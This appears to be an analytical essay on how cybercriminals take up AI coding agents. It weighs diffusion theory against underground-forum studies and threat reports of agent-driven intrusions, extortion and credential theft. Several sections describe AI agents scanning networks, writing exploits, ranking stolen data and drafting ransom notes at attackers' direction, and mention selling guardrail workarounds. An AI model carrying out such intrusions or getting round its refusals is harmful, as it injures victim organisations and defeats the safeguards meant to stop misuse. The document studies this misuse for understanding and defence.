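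Rogers's theory was mostly about helping useful things spread, such as better seed among farmers. Criminals have opponents who want them to fail, so Dupont and colleagues propose adding "change retardants" to the theory, meaning forces that discourage or delay adoption. Their examples include fear of arrest or betrayal, rumours that damage the reputations of people who promote a tool, well-publicized failures, and contradictory information that leaves people unable to decide. Established security habits can also rule out an untested tool. The researchers suggest that police could use these forces deliberately, for instance by flooding markets with bogus products.

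This is a reasonable addition, but the list has no measurements so far. Someone could use almost any item on it to explain slow adoption, and could explain fast adoption by saying that the forces were weak. To test the idea, a researcher would have to say in advance which group should be slower and by how much. For example, fear of monitoring should delay people who use a company's agent more than people who run a model on their own computer.

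Mistrust could also speed adoption. A criminal who fears that a hired programmer will run off with his money has a reason to use a coding agent instead. But he may also fear that the AI company will report him. Whether mistrust slows adoption depends on which fear is stronger, and that may well differ between a beginner with little to hide and a ransomware developer wanted by the police.

### Uptake will be patchy, and standard tasks will come first

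Anyone making predictions in late 2026 already knows something about how coding agents have spread, and can wrongly credit a theory with predicting it. It is fairer to rely mainly on ideas and findings older than the agents. Six predictions follow reasonably well from those.

One prediction is that uptake will be patchy, as it was for crime services on Hack Forums and the anonymous markets. *Entanglement* (2022), a study of people on an internet marketing forum, suggests that uptake of those services was patchy partly because many of the tasks behind a cybercrime require computing skills but not necessarily secrecy. For example, a criminal who needs an ordinary website can hire an ordinary web developer and doesn't need a crime service.

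The record would predict that people who already write or commission code will take up agents quickly, and that people who can cheaply buy a finished criminal product will not. This is more useful than predicting only that uptake will be patchy, since hardly anything spreads evenly. The prediction would be wrong if booter customers took up coding agents about as fast as booter owners.

Criminals should use coding agents for standard tasks, such as building websites and writing small scripts, before they use them to build custom attack tools. Rogers's attributes favor standard tasks because a user can try one in an afternoon and see whether it works. Innovation research also suggests that people copy early successes from elsewhere before they explore everything a technology can do, and legitimate programmers supply plenty of examples.

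Transaction-cost theory seems to predict the opposite. Because commissioning custom malware from a stranger is so risky, criminals have the most to gain from an agent that could write it for them. If custom attack tools turned out to be the main early use, the crime record's prediction would be wrong and the transaction-cost argument would look better. If standard tasks come first, that will be weak evidence for the crime record's prediction, because the simpler forecast that criminals do what other programmers do also predicts it.

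### Skilled users will gain first, and sellers will package the tool for everyone else

Rogers's attribute of complexity implies that skilled users will gain before novices. An agent removes much of the typing, but someone still has to notice when a program does the wrong thing. Earlier crime tools followed the same pattern. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, argue that very few criminals have the skills and resources to devise new methods, and that everyone else benefits once guides and better interfaces make the methods easy. Ten or twenty years ago, using a botnet or laundering money through cryptocurrency took considerable technical knowledge, but beginners now do both routinely. In 2015 teenagers used a type of attack developed before they were born to break into the British internet provider TalkTalk.

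The prediction would be in doubt if most of the first few dozen people convicted of crimes involving coding agents had never programmed before. But police may catch beginners more often, so the programming histories of people who sell working tools would also be useful evidence. The prediction would clearly be wrong if newcomers produced reliable tools as early as experienced programmers did, or earlier.

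The fourth prediction is that sellers will then package agents for unskilled customers, as they did with booters and Zeus. A decent argument against this is that AI companies have already done much of the packaging, since the user only has to describe what they want. That leaves criminal sellers to get around the guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) or to sell an agent already set up for a particular crime. The prediction is right only if sellers gain steady, paying customers; a burst of advertisements would not be enough. It would be wrong if beginners got what they needed directly from ordinary products, or if they kept renting the old services and ignored the new packages. The first outcome would also support the simpler forecast.

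### Cash-out and administration will limit growth

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire copied the website of Love2shop, a gift voucher company, and bought Google adverts to place his copy above the real site. He made £6,000 in a week. When police arrested him, they found 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000 between them. The police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton consider it run-of-the-mill. A coding agent might have built the website faster, but he would still have needed accounts to receive the money.

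More generally, the six-stage model predicts that speeding up one stage won't increase a group's income if another stage is the bottleneck. Suppose a ransomware group can break into ten companies a month but can handle negotiations and laundering for only four. If an agent doubles the number of break-ins, the group still collects at most four ransoms a month. The fake antivirus business collapsed after banks and others froze its payments, which shows how much a criminal business can depend on its ability to collect money.

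Administration is a less certain limit than cash-out. The interviews with booter operators showed how much dull work these businesses involve, and Hughes and colleagues treat automating it as a key barrier to growth. But they note that legitimate companies are putting much of their effort into AI for this kind of work. An agent that answers customers and keeps servers running could remove the administrative limit but not the cash-out limit, because laundering depends on banks, exchanges and people willing to take risks.

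The prediction would be wrong if criminal income grew severalfold without matching growth in laundering. It would be partly wrong if one or two people began to run businesses that used to need a dozen, even if they still struggled to get the money out.

### Takedowns will move activity more than they end it

The last prediction has the least support in the record. It rests on the idea that weak defenders let a crime grow, and that people with customers and working methods have good reason to start again after a takedown. A reader commenting under the Light Blue Touchpaper post wrote that someone who loses their servers can get a new credit card and rebuild with the scripts they used last time. Coding agents should make this easier. Users who lose access to one company's agent can also try another, or download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision.

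However, Akyazi and colleagues did not find that the trade in services moved to Hack Forums after police closed the big anonymous markets, and the fake antivirus business collapsed instead of moving. The trade from the closed markets may have gone somewhere that nobody was counting. This is a recurring problem with claims of displacement, because a site's activity falls in the same way whether it stops or moves elsewhere.

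A fair test would have to follow several forums, AI providers and sellers at once. The prediction would be wrong if a large takedown halved criminal use of agents across all of them and use was still that low a year later. It would be right, at least for that kind of takedown, if use fell sharply on one provider's service and rose by a similar amount elsewhere within a few weeks.

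## What do underground forums show about the uptake of AI coding tools?

Two studies have looked for AI on underground forums, the obvious place to start testing these predictions. Dupont and colleagues read a small set of conversations from the first seven months of 2025, when coding agents were just reaching ordinary programmers. Hughes and colleagues cover the period from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 10 July 2026. Both studies show what people on the forums did with AI and what they thought of it, but neither counted how many people used it.

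### Early 2025: experiments and doubts

Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a company that collects posts from cybercrime forums. They asked its AI search tool how forum members discussed AI and its malicious uses, and got 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. After reviewing a summary of each, they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. They left out threads about pornographic images, which came mainly from low-level forums, and threads about automated cryptocurrency trading, which looked like attempts to swindle other criminals. They also left out long lists of free AI tools that didn't discuss how criminals might use them.

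Almost half of the 163 threads came from XSS and exploit.in, which the researchers class as elite forums, so the sample is not limited to boards that anyone can join. The researchers rated the technical level of the conversations as low in 40% of cases, medium in 28% and high in 32%. These ratings measure knowledge of AI rather than hacking skill, and beginners and experts may have posted in the same thread.

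People mostly discussed mainstream products. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads that mentioned legal AI tools, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. Many users were unimpressed. They most often doubted that AI could do what its promoters claimed, since the code it wrote was often wrong or unsafe. A few rejected AI altogether. When one user claimed to have written several remote access tools with DeepSeek, another replied, "Use a crutch if you can't walk on your own. I can run." Some warned that AI companies could read whatever users typed and might pass it to the police. Others complained that chatbot-written posts were making the forums worse.

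Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still "experimental curiosity". A small core of innovators was trying things out and arguing over which models to use and what for. They had more promising ideas for scams, such as rehearsing a phone call with a chatbot, than for malware.

This describes the conversations fairly, but the evidence that the core was small is weaker. The researchers infer it partly from how little they found among nearly 700,000 posts, and people don't necessarily post about the tools they use. They also searched for malicious uses, so they would probably have missed someone who sold malware and used AI only to build a website for it. Yet the history of crime services suggests that uptake should begin with routine work like this.

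### How Hughes and colleagues chose what to read

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. Their search terms included "Claude" and "vibe coding", as well as more general words such as "model", "prompt" and "generative". They collected every thread in which at least one post contained a search term, then dropped those that began before November 2022. This left 97,895 threads, the last from 10 December 2025.

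There were too many threads to read them all, so the researchers picked about 3,200 in three ways. They drew 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 at random from groups that a statistical model had sorted by topic. The remaining 2,603 were threads that a language model, running on the researchers' own computers, had marked as being about vibe coding or "vibe hacking". Two researchers then read the sample and labelled it by theme, and one of them read more than 20,000 other discussions.

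The language model's picks were longer and more detailed than the random ones, and almost all of them were about coding. The random samples showed that other uses of AI, which the researchers had not told the model to look for, were far more common. Reading only the model's picks would have given a badly distorted idea of what forum members did with AI.

### Why 1.9% is not an adoption rate

The language model had to give each thread one of five labels:

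| Label | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 95,292 | 97.3% |
| Using vibe coding | 1,821 | 1.9% |
| About vibe coding | 432 | 0.4% |
| Changed how someone works | 244 | 0.2% |
| Overcame a barrier | 106 | 0.1% |

Some news outlets treated these figures as a measure of how many criminals use AI. For example, CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* described the 97.3% as threads unrelated to using AI for crime, and contrasted them with the 1.9% involved in vibe coding.

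But the 97,895 threads are not a sample of criminals, and they could include threads unrelated to AI, such as a question about a phone model. More threads like that would lower the percentage even if no one gave up vibe coding. The labels covered only coding, so "other" also included plenty of AI use, such as a scammer generating messages to victims. The "using vibe coding" label was not limited to crime, and much of the successful coding that people described was for their day jobs or hobbies.

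The labels were also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues read the threads, they found that about 80% of those given a label other than "other" did concern AI and vibe coding, but the model had almost always chosen the wrong label among the four. They therefore ignored the individual labels and used the 2,603 threads only as reading material. Even a perfect classifier would have measured how much people discuss the tools rather than how much they use them, and widely used tools can attract little discussion.

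News reports also blurred what the researchers found by reading. Euronews' *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (2026) quotes them as finding "no significant evidence" of success with AI tools. In the paper, that sentence is about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise for crime, not about mainstream coding tools. The article also appeared in May 2026, when the data behind the first version of the study were five months old.

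### Who found the tools useful up to the end of 2025

Mainstream tools did help some people. One user had spent an hour trying ten scripts to download emails and list their subject lines, but none worked as he wanted. ChatGPT then wrote one that ran correctly the first time. Hughes and colleagues found that successes typically involved standard programming tasks and users who knew what to ask for. For these users, AI mainly replaced searching for error messages and copying code from elsewhere.

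Beginners got much less out of AI coding tools. Forum members said that someone with no knowledge of programming wouldn't know which part of the code had broken or how to ask for a fix. Beginners could also buy working scripts or get them for free, so they had little reason to struggle with a chatbot. When a user explained how he had used DeepSeek to rework a crypter, a more experienced member joked that threat analysts could go home early if this was the next generation of malware. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better.

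They found most AI use outside hacking, in low-profit schemes that already depended on volume. People filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, produced e-books, and ran romance scams with generated messages and pictures. Even this took a lot of manual work. The e-book sellers pasted text between ChatGPT and a word processor, then edited it to sound human.

Forum users almost never discussed using agents to run a criminal business. Hughes and colleagues looked for people selling AI automation for booters' servers, botnets or cash-out, and found none. This is a little surprising, since booter owners have trouble finding people to do maintenance work.

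### Claude comes into wide use in 2026

The researchers later extended their data by seven months, to 10 July 2026, which added 77,395 threads and brought the total to 175,290. The added months averaged about four times as many threads per month as the earlier ones. Some of that increase may come from changes in what the database collected, so the totals can't be used to establish whether interest in AI rose fourfold.

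The rush to Claude that began in January 2026 made AI assistance the normal way to write software on many forums, though people still used it mostly for the general programming behind an illegal business. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Complaints about technical debt, meaning quickly written code that is hard to fix or extend later, also became much more common. Hughes and colleagues conclude that many people adopted vibe coding but only those already skilled used it effectively.

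Forum members also reported that prices for software services were falling and freelance programming jobs were becoming scarce. Customers may have started to write their own code, which would hurt people who sell crime services. It is equally possible that too many people were now offering to write code for them, which would benefit customers. One user had complained about this in late 2025, saying that anyone who had vibe-coded a few projects was advertising as a professional developer.

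Some members had also begun to use agents, mostly for dull administrative and maintenance tasks and for running bots. More of them discussed "phone farms", racks of real phones that make automated accounts look like ordinary users. By mid-2026, then, members were starting to use agents for administration, which the previous section treated as a possible limit on growth, but there was not yet a trade in agents that run a whole booter.

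The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended data, 548 of which a language model had picked out. At most 27 came only from other methods, compared with 600 the first time. They say a sample like this makes vibe coding look more prominent than it is. The rise of Claude probably isn't an artefact of the sampling, because a simple count of threads mentioning it also rose rapidly. But uses of AI that the researchers didn't ask the model to look for would be easier to miss in 2026 than before.

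### Vibercrime or a Stand-Alone Complex?

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with their two extremes, the ready-made criminal gang of the "Stand-Alone Complex" and the piecemeal use of AI in "vibercrime". The first name comes from the Japanese anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, in which waves of crime seem to come from nowhere in a heavily networked society. Buyers of a ready-made gang would treat it as passive income, but people would still have to do some of the work, because the tools would be unreliable and defenders would respond. Owners of booters, botnets and ransomware would also compete harder for the same servers, infected machines and customers, so cheap automation would not make them all rich.

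In "vibercrime", skilled programmers gain only a little because they have to check the AI's code. One programmer might look after more projects and work for several groups at once. Beginners enter the market with poor products built on code they don't understand.

The vibercrime and Stand-Alone Complex scenarios overlap. The researchers present vibercrime as the minimal case, but they also say it would eventually drastically reduce the number of people needed to start and grow a criminal business. A reduction that large would be much of the way to a Stand-Alone Complex, so smaller gangs wouldn't show which scenario was happening. A better sign would be whether someone with no relevant skills could buy a package and make money from it with little effort.

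Nobody in the forum data had such a package. The researchers see elements of both scenarios, with routine coding assistance from one and, from the other, large networks of bots and websites that try to evade the automated defences of search engines and social media companies. Even vibercrime, the low-end scenario, has only partly appeared. It was supposed to make it easier for beginners to get into cybercrime, but the researchers saw little sign of that up to July 2026.

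### Did criminals simply follow other programmers?

Figures for legitimate programmers are better, because coding agents often leave files and labels in the projects they work on. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had used an agent by 21 February 2026. An earlier paper from the same research, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), put the share at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025.

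The growth sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released its agent Claude Code, and again in mid-May, around the time several competitors appeared. It slowed in the autumn and then rose sharply at the start of 2026, shortly after AI companies released better models.

New projects took up agents much faster than old ones. In a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues examined about 12,800 projects created after late August 2025. By early April 2026, 72% to 76% of these had used an agent, compared with 26% to 33% of the older projects. If criminals are similar, they should use agents to write new tools well before they use them on a crypter that someone has maintained for years.

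Surveys of people give the same impression. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports in *Agents on a leash* (2026) that 59% of respondents used agents at work in April 2026, up from 31% in its 2025 survey, and that daily use rose from 14% to 37%. But only 1,100 people answered in April, and the share who used no AI also rose, from 14% to 21%, so the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also cautions that people choose to take part in the annual survey, which Stack Overflow promotes mainly to its own users.

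Put next to the forum studies, the dates match fairly well:

| Period | Legitimate programmers | Underground forums |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Uptake of agents speeds up in late February and mid-May | People experiment with malicious uses and doubt the results |
| Second half of 2025 | Growth slows from September to December | Members increasingly worry about losing coding jobs to AI |
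| First half of 2026 | Growth picks up sharply | Claude comes into wide use for general coding |

The simpler forecast, that criminals take up whatever other programmers take up, predicted the timing better than the history of crime services did. Forum members took up Claude at about the same time as everyone else. They presumably heard about it from the same news and product releases, and didn't have to wait for other criminals to recommend it. The history of crime services gives no date, and in this case it wrongly suggests slow uptake, because new methods usually take a long time to mature in the underground.

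The two curves match partly because some of the same people contribute to both. Many forum members have ordinary jobs in IT, and the success stories about AI coding came largely from those jobs and from hobby projects. When one of these members starts using Claude at work and mentions it on a forum, both curves rise even though no criminal business has changed.

The developer curve is also weak evidence about the consequences of uptake. Hughes and colleagues warn against applying patterns from the software industry directly to cybercrime, because most criminal businesses don't depend much on technical skill. If 59% of booter owners used agents, their websites might improve while the number of attacks stayed the same. Nobody knows what share of forum members use agents, so the heights of the two curves can't be compared either.

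### Patchy uptake, standard tasks and skill

On the forums, AI spread widely in advertising schemes, bot accounts and romance scams, but hardly at all in running botnets. Uptake was also uneven among legitimate programmers. In the sample that Robbes and colleagues studied, files left by agents appeared in 26% of Microsoft's projects and 2% of those of HashiCorp, another software company. Uneven uptake therefore doesn't favour a forecast based on the history of crime services over the simpler one.

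The more specific prediction was that booter owners would take up coding agents faster than their customers would. Neither forum study followed individuals, so neither can test this directly. Beginners' preference for ready-made scripts supports the prediction. The newcomers who complained about Claude in 2026 count slightly against it, because they had at least tried to build something. The forum posts don't show whether these newcomers kept trying or went back to buying, which is the important question.

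There is also some evidence against the idea that programmers adopt first. On the forums most focused on coding, AI was still controversial in 2026. Many members saw it as a betrayal of their craft and claimed they could recognize AI-written code by its style. On forums about fraud and making money, people had accepted it as normal. Skilled programmers may have used AI quietly while criticizing it in public. But if they did hold back, they did so because of their values, a reason no one would have expected from transaction costs or the history of crime services.

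People used AI for websites, small scripts and text, which fits the prediction about standard tasks well, and there was no sign that custom attack tools came first. But this is weaker evidence for the prediction than it appears, because the simpler forecast predicts the same pattern. Custom work is also the hardest kind to observe on forums, since Akyazi and colleagues found that sellers on Hack Forums often moved the conversation to private messages. Someone who had used an agent to replace a hired malware developer would have had no reason to advertise for one, or to post about it afterwards.

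The two studies agree most about skill. In both, experienced users said that AI helped people who already knew what they were doing. They have an interest in saying so, however, because skill brings status on these forums and some members sell it. One user in the study by Dupont and colleagues argued that good malware still required human expertise, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". People are also poor judges of their own productivity. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment with early-2025 tools in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer when using it.

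The complaints from newcomers are better evidence, because newcomers had no status to defend and were admitting failure. But a beginner who succeeded would have had less reason to start a thread. The prediction has held so far, but mainly because nobody has seen beginners produce reliable tools, and beginners who did might not have shown them on the forums.

### Would success show up on the forums?

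Open forums leave out closed groups and people who talk only in private, and some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. Dupont and colleagues add that members may keep valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some posts come from police or security analysts pretending to be criminals. People also now use chatbots to write posts and build up a reputation, so a rise in posts about AI may include posts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

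Hughes and colleagues reject the charge that they are missing successful uses of AI. If AI brought real gains, they argue, forum members would by now be selling tools, adapted versions and services based on it, or at least sharing guides, as happened with earlier tools, including booters. A seller who could prove that AI had made his malware better would gain both customers and prestige. The best support for this argument comes from their own data. Where AI did help, as with generated articles and pictures, people discussed their methods at length and offered services. This makes the lack of similar discussion about hacking stronger evidence that AI has not brought real gains there.

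The argument is weaker for coding agents than for booters, though, because a booter's customers needed someone to sell them attacks, while a person who wants an agent can get one from Anthropic or OpenAI. The researchers saw this on a small scale when forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human. Others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no local market developed, which was a sign that the ordinary product worked.

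There were also a few more signs of a trade in AI skills and services in 2026. Forum members were asking for AI skills and advertising them, and some offered small services such as removing the watermarks that AI companies add to images. This isn't evidence of better hacking, but the researchers had argued that little had changed partly because this kind of trade was absent.

In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggests measuring uptake more regularly by tracking what share of the criminal products on sale claim to use AI, because sellers would be unlikely to hide such a selling point. He adds that advertising does not equal adoption. Advertising may also understate adoption, since a seller who uses an agent has a good reason to keep quiet about it as long as some customers think AI-written code is shoddy. In Dupont's own study, a seller on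 XSS promoted a networking tool by assuring buyers that it was not "AI generated".

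## What do recorded attacks show that forums miss?

Forum researchers learn that someone used AI only if that person mentions it. AI companies can see what their customers type, and investigators sometimes recover an attacker's conversations with an agent from a hacked server. These records show at least one person with little apparent skill breaking into companies in the same months that beginners on forums were complaining about Claude. They contain much less evidence that anyone made money.

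### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) contains the earliest well-documented criminal cases. One criminal used Claude Code to steal organizations' data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic counted at least 17 potential victims in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

The agent looked for ways into networks, collected passwords and wrote malware, trying again when its first attempts to avoid detection failed. It also helped choose which data to copy, suggested ransoms based on the victims' finances and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal set the goals and wrote a file of standing instructions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

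The instruction file was detailed enough to suggest that the extortionist already knew how such attacks work. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, cited the case as an example of a sophisticated attacker doing alone what might once have taken a team. The case is therefore little evidence of what a beginner could do.

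In Anthropic's judgement, the other case did involve someone with little skill. A seller based in Britain had offered ransomware on several forums since at least January 2025, at $400 for the program and $800 for a full kit, plus a crypter for $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write or fix the difficult parts without Claude. Anthropic gives no sales figures, and buyers of crime tools tend to distrust unknown sellers, so the adverts are weak evidence of income. But the case exposes a gap in the forum studies, because only Anthropic could see how much of the work behind the advertised ransomware Claude had done.

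Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account, because the prompts and ransom notes in its report are simulated examples and the judgement about the seller's skill is based on private conversations. Heavy use of AI also doesn't prove that someone lacks skill. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows internals well and still left most of the programming to Claude.

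In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had also used Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets, and had got into a small number. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a progression from experimental state use to criminal use, but the dates don't fit this very well. Anthropic detected the state group in mid-September, after it had published the extortion case. An agent that often fails may even suit criminals better than spies, because an extortionist can move on to another target, while a spy usually needs to get into a particular organization.

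### A novice breaks into 14 companies

The best evidence about a novice comes from a man who broke into someone else's server, copied his AI agents onto it and ran them there. The server's owner noticed, downloaded his whole working folder and passed it to security researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 recovered sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could read his prompts and see what the agents did in response.

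The attacker typically gave vague orders such as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and copied the data. The logs record break-ins at 14 or more companies, all done with models that were at least a generation old.

He may not have been a complete beginner. His folder also contained several other stolen copies of Claude Code, and getting those takes some skill unless an agent does that too. But his security was very poor. He asked Claude to edit a résumé that included his full name and education, and the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

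He gained access to companies much faster than he could find a way to profit from them, which fits the prediction that difficulty cashing out would limit growth. Claude ranked the victims by how much their data might be worth, in a report titled "Goldmine", and eventually suggested extortion, selling the data or access, and direct theft. But Claude and Codex raised most of their objections at this stage. He also tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything, though he could have sold data without telling an agent.

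### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported a case investigated by Mandiant, its incident response business. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and collected thousands of passwords and keys belonging to other organizations. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, and that Google's researchers said the speed was new but the techniques were not.

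The person broke in, chose the aim and gave the agents instructions written in advance, so the six hours may not include all the work. This attacker probably knew more than the man in Addis Ababa, but the news reports do not describe their background.

They also give no figure for what the attacker earned. Stolen logins were already cheap, and only some of them give access to anything valuable. A criminal who collects thousands in an afternoon still has to sort them or sell them to someone who will. If many criminals do this, the price of unsorted logins will presumably fall, and the brokers who test them may gain more than the thieves.

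### Other cases, mostly involving experienced criminals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all of the work, but people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money.

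One of the few figures for money received comes from an attacker in this group, who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies after breaking into them and trying to extort them.

Another criminal in the report, a Russian speaker who had attacked hotel booking platforms, asked for $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. The same person then used agents to attack about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed every time.

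News outlets covered several other cases. *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a group that used Cursor, a commercial coding tool, to speed up its attacks. In October a security researcher spent a couple of weeks watching a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The campaign cost about $5,000, according to estimates in Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026).

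That works out at no more than $50 per company. Volkov, the access broker sentenced in Indiana, charged up to $1,000 for a way into a company's network. At that price the hacker would need only five sales to cover the costs, although access to a website is often worth much less than access to a whole network. So if the hacker can find a few buyers, the campaign could pay for itself.

Also in October, the security firm Straiker described CyberCartel, a group active since 2012. Smith (2026) reports in *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks* that the group aimed a system of agents at more than 400 banks and other financial organizations in Latin America. Straiker found over 270 attack reports, all written by AI. Straiker has not disclosed how many targets the group got into or how much money those targets lost, and it did not check the outcome for any target.

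### The same tools in different hands

None of these cases directly compares skilled and unskilled users. The closest is *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Talos collected AI logs that many people had left on computers and estimated how much each person knew. It concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI.

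One person with little understanding of programming used the model to build a basic tool for flooding targets with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could be used in attacks. But the model objected more as the tool's real purpose became clear, and the person couldn't fix or improve the tool without the model's help. In another set of logs, a tester with some security training had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none of them worked.

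Perhaps the most instructive example is a bulk emailer who understood mailing systems well but was not a software developer, and who often gave orders as short as "u do it". The AI built a platform that handled lists with tens of millions of addresses. It also left a fault in the email authentication that lasted throughout the recorded period, so Gmail began to limit the messages. Much of the later work was repairing problems that the AI's changes had caused. The emailer couldn't write the code but could spot implausible results because they knew what a mailing campaign should look like.

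Programming skill and knowledge of a criminal trade are therefore worth separating. The earlier prediction was mostly about people who already write or commission code. An agent can replace much of the programming skill, but its user still has to recognize a bad result, and someone who has sent spam for years may do this better than a programmer who hasn't.

### Why threat reports and forums disagree

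Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel ones, as any company writing such a report probably would. Security firms also benefit when readers take a threat seriously. Talos, for instance, urges companies to adopt AI agents for defence, and its parent company, Cisco, sells security products. The cases can still be true, but dull failures are less likely to be published than successes.

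AI companies also see only how their own models are used, so they miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Recovered logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, which probably makes novices look more common among successful attackers than they are. Forums underrepresent successful novices, because novices who fail have more reason to post than those who succeed.

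An invented example shows how recorded attacks and forum posts can both be accurate. Suppose 10,000 beginners and 200 experienced hackers try to break into companies with coding agents, and one in 1,000 beginners and one in 10 experienced hackers succeed. Investigators who found every success would count 10 beginners and 20 experienced hackers. They could easily conclude that beginners were half as likely to succeed, even though each experienced hacker was 100 times as likely to succeed as each beginner. The other 9,990 beginners would have failed, and their complaints would fill the forums.

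Even the number of successful attackers is uncertain, because companies investigate separately and give the same attackers different names. Trend Micro described two campaigns in Latin America that used AI agents against governments and financial organizations. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, also described two AI-assisted campaigns in the region, one of which hit government ministries. That makes four campaigns, but the true number could be smaller if the firms were watching some of the same attackers.

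### What a denominator would require

A few reports do give the number of targets as well as the number of successes:

| Attacker | Targets | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking activist attacking political groups and media | 42 | At least 14 | Anthropic |
| Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A small number | Anthropic |
| Chinese-speaking hacker, October 2026 | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 companies | Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) |
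| French-speaking credential thief | 9,180 internet addresses | Data from 54 | Talos |
| CyberCartel | Over 400 | Not disclosed | Smith |

The success rates range from about 33% for the activist to 0.6% for the credential thief, mainly because a "target" can be anything from a chosen political party to one line in a huge list. The rates also cover only attackers who had some success and were noticed, so they don't show what share of attackers use agents, or how many people tried an agent without success.

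Measuring how common agents are in cybercrime requires a full set of attacks, including those that didn't involve AI. An incident response firm could apply the same test for agent use to every break-in it investigated in a year. It would have to report the unclear cases separately, and there would be many, because an agent running on the attacker's own computer may leave much the same traces on the victim's systems as a person typing quickly.

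Insurers know how many companies they cover, so they can measure whether claims per thousand customers are rising, but they would often be unable to tell what software the attacker used. Police can examine seized computers to see how much a suspect relied on an agent, but only for the people they catch.

AI companies are best placed to answer whether novices gain much, because the answer depends on data about people who tried. Anthropic or OpenAI could publish how many accounts it banned for hacking, how many of those users got into a victim's systems, and how skilled they appeared to be. Someone with several accounts might be counted more than once, but even a rough figure would be better than a collection of striking cases.

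Incident responders, police and insurers do not seem to have published such a share for 2026. Google's September report drew on Mandiant's investigations, but the broadest statement accompanying it was an assumption. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said, "We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (quoted in The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). "Some capacity" could mean translating an email. The survey of ransomware victims does have a denominator, but it relies on the victims' own judgement.

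### Did skilled users gain first?

The British ransomware seller comes closest to refuting the prediction. If Anthropic judged the seller's abilities correctly, someone who could not write ransomware alone was offering it for sale by January 2025, as early as any attacker described here. That would count against the prediction if the ransomware was reliable. Anthropic's analysts considered it capable, but nobody has shown that anyone bought it or that it worked for buyers.

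The man in Addis Ababa got much further than the forum evidence would have suggested. He gained access and data, and his victims were harmed whether or not he found a buyer. The claim that novices gain little from agents is therefore more accurate about making money than about breaking into systems, and his case disproves the stronger claim that novices can do nothing useful with agents.

One group of apparently unskilled people does seem to earn money from AI-written code without hacking anyone. North Korean workers get remote programming jobs under false identities and send their pay home. In its 2025 report, Anthropic found that some of them seemed unable to write code or solve basic problems without Claude, yet they kept their jobs. Earlier workers had needed years of training. The scheme already brought in money through salaries, and AI could supply the programming skill these workers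 lacked.

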